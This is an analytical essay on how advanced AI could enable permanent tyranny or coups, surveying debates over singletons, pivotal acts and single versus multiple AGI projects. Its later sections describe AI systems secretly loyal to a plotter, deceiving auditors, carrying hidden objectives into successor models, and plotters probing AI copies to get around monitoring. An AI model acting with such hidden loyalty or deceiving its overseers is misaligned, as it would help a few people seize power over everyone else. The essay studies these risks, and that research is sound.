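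The reviewer at Crooked Timber replies that historians also call this era the Warring States period, which is a fair objection to anyone who remembers only the philosophers. A divided world may keep armies in competition as well as ideas.

MacAskill acknowledges that his remedy involves a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The techniques in *AGI and Lock-in* could also serve either purpose, since a stored copy of the founders' intentions could protect elections as reliably as it could protect a dictator.

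Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) accepts the earlier paper's argument and adds to it. It compares consulting an unaltered copy of an AI to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. It also argues that most future minds will probably be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator could then rule a population designed to approve of him, without needing surveillance.

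His most useful addition is the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A regime can use ten secure years to arrange the next twenty, and those twenty to arrange the next forty, so it doesn't need to be able to rule forever from the start. As a made-up example, suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in every decade. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Now suppose it has a 10% chance of falling in each stage instead, where the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. Its chance of surviving 17 stages, which take 1.3 million years, is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that a regime gets better at surviving over time. Rulers would try to do this, but no past regime has kept it up.

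MacAskill concludes that the variance in the value of the future, roughly how much possible outcomes differ in how good they are, will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Rule by a small group is only one of those events, so we can't infer much from the figure about how likely such rule is.

### Drift, quarrels and rivals

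The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of the book, but not with its claims about value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he objects that immortality does not produce stable values. He argues that cities, clubs and nations can last more or less forever, yet their values change a great deal, and that software is also immortal but "consistently rots".

An unaltered program gradually stops being useful, largely because everything around it changes. A regime's stored copy of its AI would have the same problem. The regime could let its working systems learn, and risk drift, or it could freeze society so that the old copy remains adequate. Only a regime without rivals could safely freeze society, since any other would fall behind. Drift is therefore a much more serious objection to the claim that tyranny could be permanent in one country than to the claim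 that it could be permanent over the whole world.

Rulers can also fall out with each other. AI may free them from needing soldiers and officials, but five executives who jointly control an AI system can still fight over it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. That could work if each executive could check that the system was not secretly loyal to one of the others.

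A single ruler avoids this problem, and MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly selfish, so each copy would pursue its own happiness and the copies could end up in conflict. AI systems built to be loyal would be a safer choice for him. MacAskill grants that a lone dictator might also change his mind or give up power, but he thinks this is less likely when nobody can argue back.

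Hanson's main objection is that MacAskill's AI scenario works only if one power takes over everything. He can easily imagine immortals continuing to compete in a decentralised world. The only way he thinks one power might take over is if a single AI system very quickly outgrows all of humanity, which he doubts will happen. Even then, he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so the regime would not last forever. The point about aliens is correct but gives little comfort, because a tyranny that lasted a tenth of that time would still be among the worst things that could happen.

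Lock-in could persist even if rivals survive. MacAskill notes that where defence is much easier than attack, each power could hold its own territory indefinitely, and he thinks this may be especially true of star systems. That future could contain several permanent regimes, some free and others tyrannical. People in the tyrannies would be just as trapped as under a single global regime, although this would not strictly count as extreme power concentration.

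### From 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 330

Stephen Clare tried to put a number on all this in his 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours. The first version multiplied three guesses:

10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000

The 10% was the chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge. The 3% was the chance that a totalitarian state gets it first, or that the first state to get it becomes totalitarian. The 1% was the chance that this state makes its rule permanent.

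The figure did not last. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, the forum version of the profile, mentions that the charity had already updated the article in response to feedback. The revised calculation covers roughly the next century:

25% × 25% × 5% = 0.3%, or about 1 in 330

The factors here are the chances that technology makes entrenchment possible, that a leader or group tries it, and that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The total is about a hundred times higher than before. Some of the increase comes from a change in the question, because the second factor now covers any leader or group, not just a totalitarian state, and the third no longer includes the word "perpetually". Clare's 80,000 Hours newsletter, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, put the chance at "much less than 1%", which is consistent with either version.

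If the chance of success were 50% instead of 5%, the risk would be ten times higher, at about 3% (25% × 25% × 50%), and it would be hard to argue that the problem was too unlikely to rank near the top. The arguments in this section bear most on the 5%, which combines the chance of gaining a decisive advantage with the chance of keeping it. Suppose, based on *AGI and Lock-in*, that there is a 50% chance that a dominant regime could entrench itself. Then the 5% implies only a 10% chance of gaining dominance in the first place, and anyone who thinks a decisive lead is more likely than that should raise Clare's estimate. Clare kept the number low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to resist.

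Caplan's 5% guess depends even more on how many independent countries remain. He would lower it to 0.1% if their number does not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if it falls to one.

David Althaus, who co-wrote an article on long-term risks from malevolent actors, cited the 1 in 30,000 figure in his reply to Clare. He agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of the future. He thought it considerably more likely, perhaps more than 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a sizeable part of the future and cause enormous suffering there indefinitely. Clare had assumed that other countries would have strong reasons to oppose a totalitarian superpower. Althaus answered that autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, Iran and North Korea seem to now.

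Althaus offered a deliberately naive extrapolation: autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of world GDP, so a coalition of them might end up with the same share of the future. Another commenter objected that today's autocracies share no ideology and would probably drift apart once they no longer had a common opponent, as the victors of the Second World War did. But if defence is easy, each could keep what it holds even after they drift apart. The extrapolation is weaker in assuming, as Althaus openly does, that these regimes will not reform. Most autocracies are not totalitarian, and many past ones became democracies. A regime that still has neighbours to trade with, learn from and compete against would also find it harder than a world government would to stop its values from changing. Partial control is therefore less likely to be permanent than total control, though Althaus is probably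 right that it is more likely to happen.

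## The case for one trusted project, and the turn toward distributed power

Rivals make a tyranny easier to dislodge, so people who fear permanent rule by a few usually want power to stay divided. Some of the earliest writers on advanced AI thought rivalry was the greater danger. In their view, if many governments and companies raced to build machines more capable than people, one of them might eventually make a fatal mistake, and perhaps only a single authority could stop the race.

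### A single authority to end arms races

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers gave one another preferential treatment. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and might interfere so little that people hardly noticed it.

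All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back but each party gains by pressing ahead. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a rush to colonise space that burns up its resources. He also lists extreme inequality, because a state, an elite group or an individual with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to harm everyone else, and a singleton set up beforehand might have shared the benefits more fairly. So he saw a world authority, if created in time, as one protection against a few people seizing power.

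Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied this to AI. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on collaboration, he worried that if several projects were close to success and the first stood to gain the most, all of them might sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

Suppose two equally able teams are racing. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first, and the winner's system is safe 90% of the time, so each team has a 45% chance of winning and the world surviving. If one team cuts corners, it finishes first 80% of the time, but its system is safe only 60% of the time. Its chance of winning and the world surviving rises to 48% (80% × 60%), while the careful team's falls to 18% (20% × 90%). The careful team would do better to cut corners too, which gives each team a 30% chance (50% × 60%). Both are then worse off than when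 they started, and the chance that the world survives has fallen from 90% to 60%.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on each team caring only about its own victory. If each valued a safe win by its rival half as much as its own, a careful team facing a careful rival would score 67.5% (45% plus half of 45%). If it cut corners, its score would fall to 57% (48% plus half of 18%). Merging the teams would end the race, but anything that made losing more bearable might end it too.

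Bostrom expected collaboration to increase safety, slow down progress, reduce damage from conflict, encourage the sharing of safety ideas and make outcomes fairer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose objections appear in the same summary, doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI built to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. If so, a race would do less harm than the model predicts.

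### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that nobody can simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, the leading actors can only delay this by holding back together, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide.

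The leading project therefore can't make the world safe just by being careful. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is much lower than Yudkowsky would estimate. The leader alone avoids catastrophe 90% of the time, but the chance that the leader and five followers all avoid it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and more projects will come after them. A safe but weak AI system can't stop those other projects. The first group has to use its system for a pivotal act that stops them all.

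Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, so that people could test alignment proposals against it. He also argues that a gentler act wouldn't work, because an AI system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other developer.

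This is a serious argument for letting one group act alone, but only if developers cannot agree on a halt, each additional project adds a lot of risk, and the leader has some time before the others catch up. Anyone who accepts all three assumptions may think it irresponsible to worry about who holds power afterwards.

### What the argument asks of the people in charge

Bostrom favoured only a singleton "of a good type". He warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no outside rivals to correct it. His answer in *Superintelligence* was the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted developers to adopt it early, while nobody knew who would win. A commenter in the reading group replied that everyone would support the principle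 until someone gained an advantage.

The book also discusses a "wise singleton", which has no opponents and which *Superintelligence 8* describes as patient and savvy about existential risks. Bostrom thought such a singleton would need surprisingly little ability to eventually take over much of the accessible universe; human intelligence would be enough. But a prudent tyrant could meet this definition, so wisdom of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone else will live well.

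Yudkowsky asked for much less. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that did its pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that any survivors would mean somebody had solved alignment. He needed the first group to pick the right act and do no more with its power than the act required, but he did not count on its AI having ideal values. *AGI Ruin* says almost nothing about how to make sure the group would act this way, because Yudkowsky expected everyone to die well before the question came up.

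AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, had already noticed the gap. It said one of the most concerning problems with government-led AI was that some subset of humanity might capture the benefits, since people and nations act much more on self-interest than on the common good.

### Critch on planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue for it, at least a dozen of them seriously. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects carried on, one of them probably would eventually. But he denied that the first group must attack the others. He thought a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities well before AGI, and could show them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in them and who could then help regulate the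 technology.

Critch also argued that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. To prepare to hack, sabotage or threaten every competitor, a company has to hire people who are comfortable doing so. Such people would find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and as the company grew they would start to suspect their own colleagues. If they got a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Staff would leave and talk about the plan. Rival laboratories would learn that one company intended to destroy their hardware, fear for their own safety and race harder.

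He thought humanity should have ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that disable computers, but he objected to AI companies planning and building such weapons.

Critch mostly worried that a company planning a pivotal act would provoke the race it hoped to end. Very little of his argument is about dictatorship, and it applies even if the company's leaders have the best intentions. It is strongest against a small private team. A government that openly built an emergency shutdown system by law would also alarm its rivals, but it wouldn't have to recruit people willing to break into other companies.

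Critics in the comments thought Critch had missed the point. One wrote that people who favour a pivotal act mostly do so because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or anyone else, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another questioned a premise he had accepted, arguing that a safe leading project might protect people without shutting anyone down, by deploying vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals to reach agreements. This commenter conceded a major limitation, that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

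Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch set out his alternative, in which many institutions could each do part of the job. Some states and companies might secure the internet, while others might design pulse emitters or install them in their own territory. Together they would form an "AI immune system" that shut down rogue AI agents. He admitted that this would take enormous coordination, but thought it safer because the world would change piece by piece.

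Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking how the emitters' operators would monitor every computer in the world and what they would do to countries that refused. He also asked, "are we quite sure this world dictatorship stays friendly to its citizens?" He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that Critch's version sounded milder because it was vague. Another commenter noted that non-nuclear pulse weapons probably still need explosives, so a false alarm about a computer in China could mean firing a missile at China.

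Spreading the work among many institutions changes who can abuse the coercion, although Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't remove it. If fifty countries each control the emitters on their own soil, a would-be world ruler needs the cooperation of all fifty rather than of a single laboratory. But any one country can then refuse to take part and leave a gap, which is the failure that led people to want a pivotal act.

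### Defence instead of control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative in his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023). He wanted people to speed up technology that makes defence easier than attack, so that a safe world would not need a powerful authority to police it. He called this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The areas he covered included resilience against physical attack, protection from pandemics, computer security, and tools that help people judge what is true.

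Buterin's proposal weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a single authority. If clean indoor air and fast vaccines make an engineered virus much less deadly, governments have less need to watch everybody who might build one. Such defences also work whichever laboratory wins. But the proposal is a better answer to human misuse of AI than to AI takeover, because vaccines would not stop a misaligned superintelligence that could attack in ways nobody had prepared for. The people who most want a single project usually expect that kind of attacker.

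### Davidson and Hadshar on a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several, though Davidson and Hadshar describe their research note as rough. They think it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad, but their tentative best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

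They accept that a single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But teams inside it might still race one another, and government regulation could slow a race between several companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, and a merger would remove some of those reasons.

The race with China is harder to predict. The larger the American lead, the more time the United States can spend on safety, so speeding up early could let it slow down later. Suppose America is 36 months from AGI and China is 48, a lead of 12 months. Pooling all Western computing power might cut America's time to 30 months and widen the lead to 18. But if China responds by pooling its own resources and cuts its time to 40, the lead shrinks to 10. Davidson and Hadshar add that bureaucracy might slow a centralised project, and that a project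 set up to beat China might find it politically hard to pause even with a long lead.

Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure, because they expect theft to become harder but the motive for it to become stronger. One project would have fewer systems to guard and could get the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than the separate projects would have been combined, it might even have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. Centralizing would help most against weaker thieves, who could no longer succeed, and least against China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

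They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several projects. It would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also become more entangled with the US government, since the president has limited attention to divide among projects. All this would make it easier for a small group to keep the best AI for itself and to build secret loyalties into the systems it released.

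A well-designed single project could avoid some of this. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But these limits would be policies, and the project could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Davidson and Hadshar asked what would make the project respect the limits once it had huge amounts of power, and they had seen no plan that came close to an answer.

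They say they could be wrong if governments cannot secure several projects or regulate a race between them, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and had not modelled how the risks trade off.

### The defenders of one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the best-known recent case for a government project a few months earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade and thought it should. In his view, private companies could not protect their secrets from the Chinese state, and a comfortable American lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right.

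He also answered the charge that this would concentrate power. He argued that if superintelligence is coming, somebody will command it, and he preferred an elected government with courts, a legislature and a military chain of command to the chief executive of a start-up. This is a good argument against trusting one unsupervised company, but it is weaker against several companies under public regulation, because a president who controlled the only project would face fewer independent people able to refuse or expose him.

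Others want several countries to share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains would come from an international project that has a monopoly on AGI and also makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The note treats Intelsat, an international consortium that built a global satellite network, as a better model than the more obvious comparison, CERN, the European physics laboratory. The newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English but says that the work is unfinished and that its author doesn't plan to continue it.

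Forethought's support for a monopoly is compatible with *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, because no single president would command a project that several governments control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* offers one reason to consider such a project. It suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If that would happen whether or not anyone planned it, it matters a great deal who belongs to the project.

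Intelsat offers some hope that countries could share control of a project, but less that the project could keep a monopoly. Members held shares and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in and used the system, and American dominance faded over time. But the Soviet Union built a rival, Intersputnik, and other countries launched their own satellites. This did Intelsat's members little harm, whereas in a race to AGI, one serious rival would bring back most of the danger that the monopoly was supposed to remove.

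### Bostrom's shareholders

Twenty years after *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom proposed a model much closer to ordinary capitalism. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and governments around the world buy their shares. He describes this as basically the status quo in a purer form, and says he isn't very strongly convinced of it.

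He gives three reasons. First, laws that protect property are older and better tested than a new body created for AGI would be. Second, foreign governments that own part of the leading company would gain from its success and have a voice in it, so they would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. In terms of the two-team race, this would make defeat more bearable without requiring the teams to merge. Finally, he thinks the plan has a realistic chance of being adopted even if AGI is close, because it suits the people who already run and fund AI companies and needs no new treaty.

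Bostrom compares the fairness of his plan with that of nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American state project would leave out the other 95.8%. If 4.2% of people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is also extremely unequal but slightly less so.

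That comparison is more informative about profits than about control. In one version of the plan, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class, which founders might hold, carries 1,000. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread too. But if founders held 1% of all shares, all in the special class, they would have about 91% of the votes, even if millions of people owned the remaining ordinary shares.

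Among his more unusual safeguards, a company could spread its data centres over many countries so that no single government could seize them all. Its American data centres might also shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages of approval. For example, it might take two-thirds of those governments acting together to shut them down. This would restrain a president who tried to take over the company, but it would do less to restrain a chief executive whom all those governments trusted.

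Bostrom has changed his emphasis more than his view. In 2005 he already warned about a bad singleton, and said only that he thought some singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. In 2025 he lists extreme concentrations of power among the special dangers of AI, and sees it as an advantage of his plan that a company and a government could each block the other. Yet he stays neutral on whether there should be one company or many. If competition proved too dangerous, he would let the United States license a single company and ban the rest. He also intends the plan only for the period before full superintelligence, so it could still lead to a singleton.

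### Does one project remove more risk than it adds?

Whether someone should support merging AI companies depends heavily on how dangerous they think misaligned AI is. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should support the merger if they put the takeover risk at 50%, since it would lower that risk by ten points, but oppose it if they put the risk at 10%, since it would lower it by only two. Two people could therefore disagree about the merger while agreeing about everything else, including how likely the merged company is to abuse its power.

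A merger might not reduce the takeover risk at all. It would reduce racing between American companies but might intensify the race with China, which could also raise the risk of war. Davidson and Hadshar mention that China might blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, to slow a centralised American project. In 2005 Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force could be harmful where other powers were strong, but that trying to prevent one could be harmful too. A project that included China would avoid much of this danger, but it is the hardest kind to set up.

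The case for one project is stronger for engineered pandemics. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only one developer to be careless, so fewer developers mean fewer chances. Strict rules on security and biological questions for every company could achieve some of the same benefit, as could the defences Buterin wants. One project would still help if regulators were too slow or too weak to enforce such rules, but it is hard to see how such regulators could keep the project itself in check. Davidson and Hadshar observe that good versions of both arrangements depend on the US government doing its job well.

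An American monopoly would therefore have uncertain benefits, and would fairly predictably leave fewer people able to check whoever ran it. Present arguments weigh only moderately against it, because nobody has tried either arrangement with AI this powerful. A monopoly could be the better choice if alignment turned out to need a long pause that competitors refused to join. Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than the number of projects.

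### If the leading laboratories merged

Bostrom's 2025 paper allows for one company buying up its competitors under official protection. This could happen if the three leading American AI companies asked to merge and the US government agreed to set antitrust law aside. Bostrom would want to know who could buy shares in the merged company, how the votes were divided, and whether the government had promised not to seize it. By the standard of *Superintelligence*, an agreement among three American companies would fall well short of a project for the common good, although they would race one another less.

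By Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin*, the merger would remove two dangerous projects and perhaps gain some time, but it would not save anyone unless the merged company, or someone else, then stopped all the remaining developers. Aschenbrenner would probably see the merger as a step toward the government project he expected, if the company put its work under military-grade security and answered to officials.

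Critch's objections apply less to a voluntary merger than to sabotage, because a merger does not involve breaking into anyone's property. They would apply fully if the new company planned to use its lead to shut down Chinese or European laboratories by force. He would want any such power to belong to a body outside the company.

Buterin's reasoning counts against the merger whoever runs it, because the merger would make everyone else depend on a single organisation. Davidson and Hadshar are concerned more specifically with secret loyalties hidden in AI models. If one company hid a secret loyalty in its models before the merger, engineers at two others would have the skill to find it and a commercial reason to announce it. After the merger, all those engineers would have the same employer. If the merger had to go ahead, one of their suggestions is to restrict the merged company to training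 basic models and testing them for safety, and to make it share models almost as good as its best with private companies that would compete to sell them.

The merger fails both tests in Forethought's international proposal. It doesn't create a monopoly, because foreign projects keep running, and it does nothing to stop the United States from sliding into dictatorship. Foreign governments could join later, but the company would have less reason to offer them real votes once it was far ahead.

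A merger would also be hard to undo. Three companies can still merge next year if racing gets worse, whereas a merged company with the best AI could resist being broken up, perhaps with that AI's help. When the arguments are so evenly balanced, this is a good reason to wait. The usual reply is that centralisation is inevitable, so it is better to design it well now than to have it happen in a crisis. Davidson and Hadshar agree that early planning would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but they doubt that it is. High training costs might limit the field to a few companies without reducing it to one, and governments can work through contractors, as they do for fighter jets. The law could also stop a leader from getting too far ahead, for instance by making it sell rivals the weights (a model's learned numbers) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its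 best one.

### A partial retreat

Some longtermists have clearly moved away from the idea that one careful group should win and then act for everyone. Critch argued against it in 2022, Buterin offered an alternative in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Forethought cited power concentration as its main reason to oppose a single Western project. But calling this a retreat by the whole field exaggerates how many people held the original position. Critch didn't think most effective altruists believed in pivotal acts, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to.

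Not everyone who wanted central control gave it up. Aschenbrenner published his case two years after Critch's posts, and Forethought later drafted a treaty for an international monopoly. Yudkowsky never accepted Critch's alternative, and has since called for governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, which would need strong central enforcement. The narrowest plan, in which a private laboratory secretly prepares to shut down all the others, has lost the most support, but a monopoly controlled by one or more governments still has active support.

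## The view that a small group could seize power with AI

Until now, nobody has been able to take over a country alone, because soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse to help. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. They think this could happen in an established democracy.

In "AI-Enabled Coups" (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people, hacking and running government departments, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the report came out. They don't claim to know how many people would try to seize power with it. They think the most plausible plotter starts with a much more modest aim, and might sincerely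 believe that disaster will follow if someone else stays in charge. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson compared this danger with that of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. He said that many people want more power and some of them will control powerful AI as part of their job, whereas very few people want everyone dead and they may never get hold of the best systems.

### What a refusal does

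In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. *AI-enabled coups* cites this episode, the "Saturday Night Massacre", as a case of officials refusing an order they thought unethical. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals mattered because they were public, and the outcry helped force Nixon out within ten months. If an AI system had processed the dismissal, newspapers would have had no refusal to report. Even if it had refused, the only record might have been a log entry that somebody could delete.

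Whistleblowers restrain companies in a similar way, because a chief executive who plans a crime usually has to involve someone who might report it. The most important case is soldiers, who can stop a coup by fighting it. But a coup can also succeed if soldiers do nothing, so a plotter needs much less active help than one might expect.

### Coups with very few soldiers

80,000 Hours gives three extreme examples, all from the political scientist Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both 80,000 Hours and the coups report date the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. It also succeeded only briefly, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days.

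The explanation Davidson finds most convincing for how ten people could take over a country comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014), which he summarised on AXRP. Soldiers don't want to kill their comrades or civilians, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. The plotters' main job is therefore to make everyone believe they have already won. They take the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, which is more believable than claiming that the whole country does. They occupy a few important buildings. Sometimes they call the top officers together, tell them everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

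Suppose a country has ten garrisons and one of them joins a coup. The other nine prefer the elected government, but each will fight only if it expects at least four of the others to fight too. If they all expect resistance, all nine fight and the coup fails, but if they all expect the others to stay in barracks, none of them fight and it succeeds. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so a minority can win when members of the majority don't know that most others agree with them.

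Force achieves less on its own. Yevgeny Prigozhin led thousands of mercenaries towards Moscow in June 2023 but gave up within a day, when no major unit of the regular army had joined him. De Bruin's examples don't show that ten drones could take Washington. They come from young states with small armies, and they include only plots that at least briefly succeeded, so they don't tell us how often such small groups fail. Coups hardly ever happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

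### When the soldiers are machines

Suppose the same country automates eight of its ten garrisons. The plotters control one of the eight, and the other seven are designed to do nothing when they receive conflicting orders. The two human garrisons can no longer find four others to fight beside them, so they stay in barracks whatever they expect other garrisons to do, and the coup succeeds. Davidson made the same point on AXRP, saying it would be enough for 10% of a robot army to be secretly loyal to the plotters if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a crisis.

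The designers might instead have built the seven garrisons to resist any unlawful seizure of power. Those garrisons would then fight without waiting to see what anyone else did, the two human garrisons would join them, and the coup would fail. An automated army could therefore protect a democracy better than a human one, whose resistance depends on soldiers' guesses about each other. But the outcome would depend heavily on what a few officials and engineers had decided years earlier about whom the machines should obey.

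Automation also changes what happens after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it handed back power, because the country could not function without everyone else's cooperation. A regime with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating. It could also replace its own supporters, which gives generals who understand this a good reason not to join the coup.

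Some constraints on a coup would remain. Davidson expects a president with a loyal robot army to use no more force than necessary, because appearing legitimate would still help him. Foreign powers could still intervene, as France did in Gabon, although it is hard to think of one that could do so in the United States. Unless automation were nearly complete, the plotters would probably still need people to repair drones and run power stations, and those people could refuse.

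### Loyalty to whoever is in charge

Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make government and military AI follow the law, since no democracy would knowingly buy robots programmed to overthrow it. But they worry that a series of decisions that each looked reasonable could still make these systems loyal only to a leader, which is the first of their three risk factors.

In one of their examples, an army is buying robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another example, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that will follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the managers say these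 would slow the work down. The system will therefore do things that are wrong but legal, which could include hiding a loyalty in the company's next model.

Even a well-intentioned developer would find it hard to write the correct instructions. The developer would have to decide how much legal risk a system should take, and what it should do if a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an order is lawful. The system may also have to judge events using only information from the people giving the orders, who can lie to it. An army might decide that such judgments are too difficult for machines and tell them simply to obey, with a human responsible for keeping within the law, as armies already do with drones. Davidson thinks the spirit of the US Constitution clearly forbids a robot army that does whatever the president wants, but he told AXRP that he could not be confident the text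 does, because its writers never considered the possibility.

Obedient machines would also make a coup easier to plan. A plotter today has to work out which officers would support him, and he can't ask many of them without risking arrest. *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would go along with a coup would face much less danger. With access to a copy of the system, he might test the order in a simulation. He could also use another AI to search for arguments that the military systems would accept, such as a legal loophole that human soldiers would reject. If the attempt failed, he could change the wording and try again, and the copy would have no memory of the earlier attempt. Access controls and independent monitoring would make this harder, unless he could switch them off.

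### Loyalty that nobody else knows about

Someone without a president's authority can't openly demand that the army's robots obey him. He would need AI systems that are secretly loyal to him, which is the second risk factor. *AI-enabled coups* distinguishes a secret loyalty from an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would intelligently pursue the interests of the person it really serves, even in situations nobody had planned for, much as a human spy does. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but in 2025 these objectives were crude and easy to detect.

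Building a secret loyalty into a leading model also took a lot of technical work at that time, and the engineers doing it would probably have noticed. If AI took over their work, there might be nobody left to notice. Suppose a company's chief executive has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and he tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model passes its safety tests and makes its successor loyal to him as well. A few generations later, defence contractors use the company's AI to design the software for military drones because nothing else is as good, and the AI makes that software loyal to him too. This could happen even if the contractors and the generals did nothing wrong and tested everything they bought.

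The first step is the hardest, because other models in the company might detect the attempt and oppose it, and any remaining human researchers could expose it. Once secretly loyal systems are doing the development work, they help with every later step. An army that carefully checks its drones on delivery could therefore be checking years too late. If its checks were good enough to catch disloyal drones, the systems that designed the drones might instead leave subtle flaws that the plotters could use to hack them later.

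Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that the chief executive might hesitate because an AI built to deceive everyone else about its goals could be deceiving him too. Davidson answered that the company could have much better tests than outside auditors. It would have taught the AI to pass the auditors' tests, but not its own, so the AI might be able to fool only the auditors. He also argued that a company willing to release a powerful model despite some risk of misalignment would not necessarily think the risk much higher after adding a secret loyalty.

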